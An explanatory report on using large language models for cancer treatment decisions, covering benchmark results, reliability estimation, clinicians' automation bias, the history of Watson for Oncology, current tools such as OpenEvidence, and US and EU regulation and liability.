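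Wu and colleagues tested general models on NOHARM in three arrangements. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first one's answer, and in an ensemble, a final model merges answers that several others wrote independently. Teams that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outperformed models that reviewed themselves by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and some teams with a weaker reviewer did no better than the best single model.

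Zhang and colleagues found that nine models together could not solve 42.1% of their oncology items, which might seem to conflict with these gains. They counted an item as solved if any one model got it right, and at each step added the model that solved the most new items.

| Models included | Items solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.2% |
| Adding MiniMax M2.7 | 45.3% |
| Adding GPT-5.5 | 50.7% |
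| Adding the other six | 57.9% |

Both results depend on how often the models make the same errors. Suppose two models each omit 20% of the steps that patients need. If their omissions are unrelated, both will omit the same step only 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20), so a reviewer that kept every correct step from either plan would cut omissions from 20% to 4%. If the models always omit the same steps, the combined plan will still lack 20%.

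The nine models often failed on the same NCCN guideline items. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect all nine to fail on about 4% of the items (the product of their error rates), but they all failed on 35.7%. Faults in the questions or the marking may account for some of the difference, but a gap that large suggests some decisions are hard for every current model.

The two benchmarks also score answers differently. NOHARM gives credit for each useful step, so a reviewer that adds an omitted blood test to many plans will raise the score. Zhang and colleagues counted only fully correct answers. A team of models could therefore improve its advice on most patients and still fail the items that every individual model gets wrong.

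A real team choosing among the nine models' answers would probably solve fewer than 57.9% of the items, because it would have to recognise the correct answer. For 235 items, only one model was right. That model was MiniMax M2.7 for 57 of them and GPT-5.5 for 52. A vote that required two models to agree on the correct answer would lose all 235, lowering the maximum to about 46%.

Merging several models' answers could, however, occasionally produce a better answer than any one of them. If one model's answer included a request for the woman's RAS result and another's included a request for her BRAF result, a reviewer could combine the two into a complete answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Merging would probably solve few of the unsolved items, because most answers to them had very little in common with the answer key.

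Cost seems a weak reason to leave out the last few models, although Wu and colleagues argue that they add too little to justify it. Running all nine models on the 2,005 items cost about $106, or roughly five cents an item, which is trivial compared with the price of a cancer drug. Choosing the final reviewer is harder. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 in that role when they compared teams of different sizes, but it was also one of the two models most likely to commit to an answer too soon on NCCN items. It might therefore overrule a more cautious model that had correctly asked for a missing test. A cancer centre would have to test the whole team of models on cases with missing facts.

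Using several copies of one model is less promising. In the brain tumour study, agents that used the same model and discussed cases freely had an F1 score of 0.71, against 0.69 for a single agent that planned an answer and then criticised it. Liu and colleagues found that free discussion also led to more agreement without supporting evidence. The copies had different roles but the same training, so they probably had the same gaps.

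### Estimating when an answer is unreliable

When a model cannot answer a question, it is often safest for it to abstain, but a confident tone does not show whether it should have done so. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model on the NCCN items, acknowledged conflicting data in its reasoning only twice, while Qwen 3.6-Plus did so 24 times.

*CancerGUIDE* estimates reliability from how much a model's answers vary. Thirteen oncologists read the notes of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer and traced each patient's path through the NCCN guideline, which took about 46 minutes per patient. The best models, o3 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, reached the same treatment as the oncologist in 36.4% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 11.2%. These models are no longer current. The task was also hard for oncologists, since two who traced the same 11 patients chose the same treatment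 for seven.

With accuracy that low, it would be very useful to know which answers to trust. The researchers asked each model about the same patient several times and measured how often its path and its treatment stayed the same. They also measured how often other models chose the same path. A simple statistical method, logistic regression, then turned these measures into an estimated probability that the treatment was correct:

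z = b₀ + b₁ × agreement with itself + b₂ × agreement with other models + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The method finds the weights (b₀, b₁ and so on) that best fit a set of patients for whom the oncologists' answer is known. The researchers used about 70% of their data to fit the weights and the rest to test the result. Agreement with other models was the most informative measure.

On the test data, the method achieved an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.804, where 0.5 is chance. If we picked one correct and one incorrect recommendation at random, the correct one would have the higher estimated probability about 80% of the time. The average slightly overstates how well the method works, because it includes Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers were so often wrong that its errors were easy to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, using only measures of the model's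 own consistency gave an AUROC of 0.582, not much better than chance.

AUROC measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, not whether its probabilities are accurate. A method that gave every correct answer 90% and every incorrect one 80% would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but an oncologist who took the 80% literally would trust answers that were all wrong. Before showing such percentages to doctors, a hospital would need to check that about 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" are correct.

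The researchers also tried to find errors without using the oncologists' answers. Inconsistency between repeated answers revealed 40% of the models' errors. Suppose a model gives the wrong recommendation for 64 of 100 patients. A check that caught 40% of those errors would flag about 26 and miss 38. Even if it never flagged a correct answer, more than half of the 74 recommendations that passed would be wrong. The check would be much more useful for a model that was usually right.

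Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct when they share a source of error. They are trained on much of the same text, so they may all repeat advice from an old edition of a guideline. They may also make the same assumption about a patient, as the models in the Korean insurance study did when they treated unstated conditions as met. If several models assumed that the woman's tumour had no RAS mutation, they could all recommend panitumumab every time. The method would then rate a dangerous recommendation as very likely to be correct.

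Asking one model the same question twenty times can show that it is consistent, but it does not close the gap because the answers are not independent. Comparing models from different companies is a better check, but still imperfect. Zhang and colleagues found that some pairs of models, including GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus, received the same mark on about 80% of items.

Checking the patient's facts can catch errors that all the models share. Liu and colleagues added rules that can block a recommendation if, for example, a required finding is missing or the guideline is out of date. When they deleted a decisive finding from the record, the system deferred its recommendation in 84.2% of cases and gave a harmful one in 5.8%. Overall, the rules lowered the rate of harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points but raised the rate of unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 points.

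For panitumumab, such a rule could be short: do not recommend the drug unless the record contains a RAS test that found no mutation. Conventional software could apply it regardless of how confident the models were. But experts would have to write and update similar rules for every drug, and the panitumumab rule would fail if an LLM misread an old letter and recorded a test that the woman had never had.

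## Does a clinician's check make the advice safe?

Developers usually expect a clinician to review every output and take responsibility for it. In trials, doctors who can consult a model make better decisions on average, but they fail to use much of its good advice and accept some of its bad advice. There is very little evidence on how often oncologists catch a model's mistakes.

*AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports the usual view, as Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology put it at a conference. She said that she would never let an AI agent place orders for her, and that she considers herself responsible for any order with her name on it. She would therefore be accountable for a mistake, but she could still miss it. To find it, she needs time to review the advice, enough knowledge to reach a view without the tool, and a way to see what the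 advice is based on. The error also has to be visible in what she reads.

Suppose a model recommends panitumumab for the woman with metastatic colon cancer. An oncologist who knows the drug will look for a RAS result, find none and reject the advice. If the tool displays "RAS: no mutation" because it misread an old letter, the oncologist will catch the error only if she opens the letter. Another panellist, Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network, said that an agent that cannot find a biomarker result should report it as unknown, not negative. He would not adopt a tool unless he could trace how it reached a recommendation.

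### Why a missing test is hard to notice

If the model instead recommended FOLFOX with bevacizumab and left out the RAS and BRAF tests, the oncologist would have no wrong drug to question. She would have to list what the patient needs herself and compare that list with the plan to notice the missing tests. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one when the doctor trusts it.

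The evidence on how well people detect omissions is less clear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in text for physicians to review. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The tasks differed, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often an oncologist would notice a missing RAS test, but they suggest that reviewers miss many errors of both kinds.

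Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists facts an LLM may have left out when it summarised a hospital stay. Two clinicians each reviewed the tool's ten most likely omissions for 25 summaries. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.8.

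A second model may not be much help as a checker. According to Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, LLMs that grade clinical notes detect added or altered content well, but were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. The LLMs improved somewhat when they had to check each fact from the original conversation against the note. A similar approach might help oncologists. If the tool's output always included a line for RAS status, a missing result would appear as an empty field.

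### Leaving out good advice

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, for a total of 606 plans. For two cases they could use the internet and medical reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians could not explain the results.

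The plans were scored with a version of the F1 score in which a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone.

One reason is that many physicians hardly used GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 exchanged messages with it, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who did not, but they chose when to use it, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the physicians or the cases.

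Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone. The physicians must therefore have included useful steps that the model missed.

This does not mean doctors should accept everything a model recommends. Adding steps improves NOHARM scores because most of the severe errors are omissions. But in chemotherapy an extra drug can be dangerous. Adding panitumumab to bevacizumab and chemotherapy, for example, shortened survival. The study may also overstate how much the physicians missed, because the automatic grading was strict and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not think to write down.

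Studies have found mixed results on whether AI improves doctors' diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly outperform AI alone.

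### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias, conducted in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, none specifically about cancer treatment, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

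Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three vignettes with flawed advice, physicians offered that advice scored about 28 points lower on those vignettes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

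The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. On three vignettes, only one of the two groups had correct answers to consult. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from correct answers helping that group, rather than from flawed advice leading physicians in the other to abandon a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw advice from a retrieval tool built on Llama-4 Scout. Across 736 decisions by 46 dermatology physicians, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

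The table shows what happened when the advice could have changed the outcome. "Source seemed to support it" means the doctor judged that at least one of the tool's citations supported its answer.

| Situation | What the doctor did | Source seemed to support it | No source seemed to support it | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | Adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
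| Doctor right, tool wrong | Abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The doctors thus rejected good advice about as often as they accepted bad advice, a little over a third of the time in each case. They paid attention to the evidence, but a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer usually persuaded them. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its source supported it.

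Experience may protect doctors from wrong AI advice, though the evidence conflicts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. But in a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

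Doctors may find it especially hard to catch an AI's mistakes when their own knowledge can't help them. DHInsights reports on a July 2026 study that asked medical professionals to judge a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly classified patients by how sensitive they were to the treatment. The participants tended to trust the classification even when the results in front of them contradicted it.

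### Studies with cancer doctors

Few studies have tested cancer doctors in this way. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), Hussain, Lam and colleagues asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Sixteen were fellows or fully trained specialists in blood diseases and cancer, and the rest were residents in internal medicine. The AI was a simulated model that predicted survival and side effects, not an LLM.

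The physicians first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured the same treatment, and then saw the model's predictions for the individual patient. In one scenario, the model predicted that this treatment would give the patient no survival benefit, and 23 of the 32 physicians (72%) switched to the alternative. The researchers then told them that the model's training data had not included patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again.

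Hussain and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of automation bias. But in this scenario the patient would not have qualified for the trial either, so switching back was not clearly right. It is more worrying that most physicians could not describe what they had just read about how the model had been validated. Such a notice may do little to prevent overreliance in a hospital that depends on it.

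Drafts from an LLM can also influence what cancer clinicians write. In Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, GPT-4 drafted replies to questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. Without editing, 58% of the drafts were safe to send and 7.7% posed a safety risk. The errors tended to involve how urgent the problem was rather than medical facts. Replies that clinicians wrote with a draft differed significantly in content from those they wrote alone, which suggests that the draft shaped their judgement.

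Better explanations might help oncologists check advice. In a 2026 randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues broke AI treatment recommendations into separate claims and linked each one to a guideline. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Higher trust is an improvement only if the links make doctors trust good advice more than bad advice, so researchers have to measure that difference. In the dermatology results, apparent support from a source made doctors more likely to accept good and bad advice alike.

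A trial in Guangzhou, China (NCT07504367) is testing LLMs with junior cancer doctors. It randomises 40 doctors, according to FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports*. TrialX lists 20 patients as well as the 40 doctors, which probably explains the registered enrolment of 60. The doctors have three to five years' experience in oncology, surgery, radiation oncology, radiology or pathology. They write tumour board reports for patients with lung, breast, colorectal, stomach or liver cancer, using either an LLM or ordinary information searches.

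The trial's main outcomes are the accuracy of the recommendations and the time taken to write the reports. Clinical Trials Finder's *Evaluating Large Language Models as Decision Support Agents in Pan-Cancer Tumor Boards* lists the trial as recruiting, with a start date of January 2026. The trial does not appear to have reported results yet. Its accuracy results could show whether junior doctors do better with a model. But the registered summary does not mention planted errors, and without them the trial may tell us little about how often the doctors catch a serious mistake.

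### The time and skill that checking takes

A thorough check can take as long as making the decision. In the *CancerGUIDE* study, oncologists needed about 46 minutes to trace one patient's path through the NCCN lung cancer guideline. At that rate, checking the advice for 12 patients would take more than nine hours, though some of the time in the study probably went on recording each step for the researchers. A doctor who checks less thoroughly to save time will probably miss more errors.

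Radiation oncologists encountered this problem when Ehsan, Jang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for *What matters when generative artificial intelligence enters the clinic* (2026). Two of the oncologists scored the tools on four tasks based on real cases, in August 2024 and again in March 2025. Summaries of radiology reports and consultation notes contained almost no invented facts and scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy.

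The hardest task was planning radiotherapy for a cancer that had spread to the spine. Gemini and Copilot needed several follow-up questions and gave inconsistent answers. Between the two tests, ChatGPT's score for consistency and the need for follow-up rose from 3 to 4. Copilot's stayed at 1. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that checking the treatment advice cancelled out any time saved, but they do not report timings, and they tested one case per task on free tools that have since changed. The contrast between summaries and treatment decisions is more likely to last than the scores, because a doctor can check a summary against one document but may have to work through the whole case to check a treatment plan.

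Doctors also need to keep the knowledge they need to check AI advice. Blakely worries that clinicians who rely entirely on AI will lose skills, much as her children can't find their way without GPS. This is one oncologist's concern, not a measured effect. The trials described above could not detect such a loss, because they tested doctors on a few cases over a short period. A study of skill loss would have to test doctors without the tool, both before they adopt it and after months of use.

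Limited knowledge can be a problem even when a doctor has lost no skill. Blakely practises in a rural area and now treats cancers she once rarely saw, and she compares OpenEvidence's answers with what colleagues tell her. A tool is especially useful to a doctor in that position, but she is also less likely to recognise when its advice is wrong.

### How many errors get through

How well a doctor's check protects patients depends on the share of errors that doctors catch. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are seriously wrong. If doctors catch 80% of those errors, they stop 40 and miss 10.

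If 40 of the 50 errors are omissions (roughly the proportion among severe errors on NOHARM) and doctors catch omissions only half as often as other errors, they miss 24 omissions and 2 other errors, or 26 in total. The last row of the table uses the upper end of the range from the study of planted errors.

| Share of errors caught | Omissions missed (of 40) | Other errors missed (of 10) | Total missed |
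|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of both kinds | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 40% of omissions, 80% of others | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| One third of both kinds | 27 | 7 | 33 |

A more accurate model could make doctors less careful, as Wu and colleagues warn, but patients might still be safer. If only 1% of 1,000 recommendations were seriously wrong and doctors caught 20% of those errors, they would miss 8, slightly fewer than the 10 in the first row. Nearly all of the safety would then come from the model's accuracy, because the doctors' checks would stop only 2 errors.

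The calculation also leaves out the good advice that doctors reject. Suppose 100 of the 950 sound recommendations would each correct a mistake in the doctor's own plan. If doctors ignored 36% of those 100, as the dermatology physicians did, 64 mistakes would be corrected and 36 would remain. Patients could then be better off than if the doctors had worked without the model, even with 26 seriously wrong recommendations getting through, provided the corrected mistakes were about as serious as the new ones. A hospital cannot work out this balance from the errors its doctors report, because doctors cannot report the errors they miss.

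## Which tools are already in use, and what does the law require of them?

Before LLMs, IBM's Watson for Oncology was the best-known software for recommending cancer treatments. Hospitals around the world bought it before any published study had shown how it affected patients, and IBM withdrew it in 2022. Doctors now consult LLM tools on a much larger scale. In the US, whether such a tool counts as a medical device depends largely on what data it processes and how it presents its advice.

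### Watson for Oncology

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. When reporters visited a hospital in Florida, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already identified for a 73-year-old with lung cancer.

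A few dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York taught IBM's Watson which treatments they preferred, and its recommendations came from those preferences. It did not learn from how long patients lived. It searched the medical literature only for studies to accompany the recommendation, although IBM's executives spoke of the huge amount of data behind it.

*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) describes two internal IBM presentations from 2017. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) replied that old records do not reflect the newest treatments, which is reasonable, but an invented case contains only the complications that its writer thinks of.

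In one example from the presentations, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warned against giving it to such patients because it can cause fatal bleeding. MSK believed the recommendation was part of a system test, not advice for a real patient, and the documents contained no reports of harm to patients. IBM said it had since released 11 updates and added national guidelines.

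Hospitals mostly judged Watson by concordance, or how often it agreed with clinicians. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. Results varied even between studies of colorectal cancer in China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 67% agreement for 175 patients, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% for 250 patients in Shanghai. For stage IV disease the figures were 47% and 88%, although the first comes from only 17 patients.

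Agreement rates also depended on how agreement was defined. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies with full data on 1,738 patients. The tumour board's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments for 55% of patients, and including treatments listed "for consideration" raised the figure to 84%. One of the internal presentations described IBM's own concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

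IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology on 7 January 2022, according to Duwe, Mercier and colleagues (2024) in *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*. They attribute this to the tool's difficulty in extracting facts from medical records, its reliance on one US hospital's practice, and its inability to justify its decisions. Commercial reasons probably contributed too, since two weeks later IBM announced it was selling its Watson Health data and products to an investment firm (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

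Watson, which was not an LLM, ranked treatments that its trainers had entered for a fixed list of cancers, 13 by 2018. An LLM composes its own answer and will respond to a question about any cancer, including one on which nobody has tested it. Updating Watson was also slow, and MSK's lead trainer called it "a struggle" after the treatment of metastatic lung cancer changed within a week. A hospital that uses an LLM with retrieval can instead replace the guideline document the model draws on.

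Watson's failures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate current LLMs are. But LLMs share some of its problems, including misreading long records and recommending treatments that a hospital cannot provide. Hospitals could also buy LLMs the same way they bought Watson. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that Watson's buyers may have been unable to tell marketing claims from the prospective evidence they would expect for a drug.

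### Tools in use in 2026

OpenEvidence, a medical search tool and chatbot, is free to US clinicians who verify their licence. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that it had 1.12 million users in September 2026. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, reported over 40 million queries in 30 days, or about 36 per user. These figures cover all of medicine and do not show how many queries influenced a cancer patient's treatment.

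The company added three oncology sources in 2026:

| Date | Source | What the oncologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| April | NCCN guidelines | The most relevant treatment pathway, with a link to NCCN's website |
| May | ASCO guidelines | Recommendations drawn from the text, figures and flowcharts, with links |
| September | OncoKB, MSK's database of cancer mutations | What a mutation does, which drugs target it and how good the evidence is |

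MSK is also building OpenEvidence into its version of Epic, a widely used system for patient records. OneOncology, a network of US cancer practices, and Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, have adopted OpenEvidence too.

OpenEvidence wrote in its April announcement that its NCCN content had passed "a rigorous NCCN quality assurance process", and in May it described a thorough evaluation of its ASCO content. Neither announcement gives an error rate. The company's chief medical officer, Travis Zack, acknowledged that decision trees are a challenge for language models, which fits the models' poor results on branching guidelines.

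The evidence is more encouraging for OncoKB, which resembles the structured database that helped the model in the Dana-Farber study. That study did not test OpenEvidence, though.

OpenEvidence also advertises that its new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. MedQA's answer key contains errors, so a perfect score is odd unless the company used a corrected version or the model had seen the answers in training. More importantly, these are not the scores of the model most doctors use. Darwin is available only by application, and the default is Osler, a faster model that answers in about five seconds.

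Independent results for OpenEvidence are less favorable. General-purpose models outperformed it on three medical benchmarks, according to the review of AI in lung cancer cited earlier, and the *User Beware* case series found dosing errors in the tools it tested, including OpenEvidence. Neither result shows how often OpenEvidence recommends the wrong chemotherapy. Its competitors include Doximity, Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate, and tools from AMBOSS and Medscape. NOHARM has scored the AMBOSS and Medscape tools, but it does not test the choice of chemotherapy either.

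Fierce Healthcare reports that Nadler told Forbes OpenEvidence plans to use the MSK and NCCN data to develop its own treatments. A company that sells a drug and advises doctors on which drug to choose has a conflict of interest. Hospitals should ask how OpenEvidence would keep the two businesses separate.

### The four US criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Since 2016, the law has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets them:

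1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

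Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, and software that advises patients directly is a device. Under the first criterion, two tools that recommend the same drug can have a different legal status. If an oncologist types in the result of an approved test for EGFR mutations and the software lists matching lung cancer drugs, it can be exempt. If the software works from the file of genetic variants that a sequencing machine produced, it is a device, because FDA treats that file as a pattern.

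The fourth criterion excludes software for urgent decisions, since a doctor may not have time to check the advice. This rules out a sepsis alarm for a patient with a fever and few neutrophils, but not software that suggests chemotherapy for next week.

FDA also recommends that exempt software identify the information it needs, describe how its developers tested it, and flag missing information for the doctor. For the woman with colon cancer, the software would display "RAS: no result found" next to the treatment options. These are recommendations, so a developer may use another method that lets the doctor review the advice.

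The largest change in January concerned the third criterion. FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to invent options when a guideline pointed to one best treatment. FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

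Lawyers disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but chosen not to enforce it. Covington's reading is closer to the guidance's wording. The difference matters to developers because FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a change in the law.

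Covington also points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The exception may be narrow in oncology. NCCN lists more than one first-line regimen for the woman with colon cancer, whatever her RAS and BRAF results, so a single regimen named by software could rarely be called the only appropriate one.

### Applying the criteria to two tools

Suppose a hospital is considering two tools. With the first, an oncologist types a question and receives the matching NCCN passages, a list of options and links to the source. The second reads the patient's record and names one regimen. The table shows how FDA's criteria would probably apply to each.

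| Criterion | Guideline search tool | Tool that reads the record and names a regimen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it reads written reports, but not if it analyses scans or raw sequencing data |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met for written reports and individual test results |
| 3. Supports the doctor's judgement | Met, because it lists options | Not met, though FDA would not enforce the rules if only one regimen were appropriate |
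| 4. Doctor can review the basis | Met if she can see the source and its date, and how it applies to the patient | Met only if she can also see which facts it used and which were missing |

The first tool is probably exempt. The second is probably a device, which would normally need FDA clearance or approval before sale. But its developer could change the output from one regimen to a ranked list, and FDA's examples of exempt software include a prioritised list of approved chemotherapy drugs with the supporting studies. The model might then need no FDA review, even though it would still tend to overlook a missing RAS result. The developer would make the initial judgement about whether it met the exemption criteria.

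Some of FDA's other examples describe software that would be safer for this patient. Software can be exempt if it suggests treatments and recommends that the doctor consider a companion diagnostic test, which shows whether a particular drug suits the patient. So can software that uses a chemotherapy drug's current label to identify eligible patients. Panitumumab's label excludes patients whose RAS status is unknown, so a tool that declared this woman eligible would not fit the second example.

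OpenEvidence's April and May announcements do not mention FDA clearance. When OpenEvidence uses a guideline to answer a typed question, it looks much like the first tool. Within Epic, it will also have information about the patient, so its legal status could depend on whether it gives the oncologist a list of options or a single instruction.

### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that it would sort uses by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how much the software does:

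- It provides information without directing an action.
- It directs the doctor towards an action.
- It acts under a professional's supervision.
- It acts alone.

The guideline search tool would probably be at the first level, and the tool that names a regimen would probably be at the second. An agent that drafted the chemotherapy order might reach the third.

FDA is considering a form of testing modelled on how doctors qualify. A developer would first test a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example by running the device on real patients' data without showing doctors the output. After release, periodic tests and reviews of sampled answers could detect a decline in performance. FDA might accept more uncertainty before release if this monitoring were in place, though Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do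 so in the past.

The paper also raises the question of whether agents need extra scrutiny, because they take several steps and give people fewer chances to intervene. Many tools run on general models, and another idea, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is to let the developer of such a model give FDA confidential information about it. Makers of medical tools could then refer to that information in their applications.

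Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the new levels would fit with the three existing device classes. Lenz objects that FDA does not discuss how a developer should set the standard that varying outputs must meet. For a cancer tool, setting that standard would include deciding how many omitted RAS tests are acceptable.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no rules, and FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers. The paper concerns software that counts as a device, so unless the exemption changes, the new tests would not apply to a tool that meets the four criteria, even if many oncologists use it.

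### Rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to inform decisions about an individual patient's treatment. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can check. A program that only finds guideline documents would normally fall outside the rules, but one that used this woman's details to list her options would probably be covered.

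The class depends on the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in all these classes before they are sold. The wrong chemotherapy can kill, so a tool that names regimens could well be class III.

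The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, and must comply from 2 August 2028. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses that includes hiring and emergency triage of patients.

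A cancer treatment tool that counts as a device has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties. The delay does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

### Who may be liable

Suppose the second tool misreads an old letter and displays "RAS: no mutation", and the oncologist prescribes panitumumab without opening the letter. The woman has a severe skin reaction, and a later test finds a RAS mutation.

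In the US, the patient could sue the oncologist for malpractice. A court would generally consider whether a reasonably careful oncologist would have checked the original result. The tool's advice would not automatically excuse the oncologist, particularly if the tool had linked to the letter. If a hospital employed the oncologist, it might have to pay for the mistake. The hospital might also be at fault if it had ignored earlier reports of misread letters or given the oncologist no time to check.

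The woman could also sue the developer, but it is less clear how US product liability law applies to software. The developer would probably argue that the doctor made the decision. MSK took a similar position on Watson, stating that treatment decisions require the treating physician's judgement. A contract between the hospital and the developer could determine who ultimately pays, but she could normally still sue either one.

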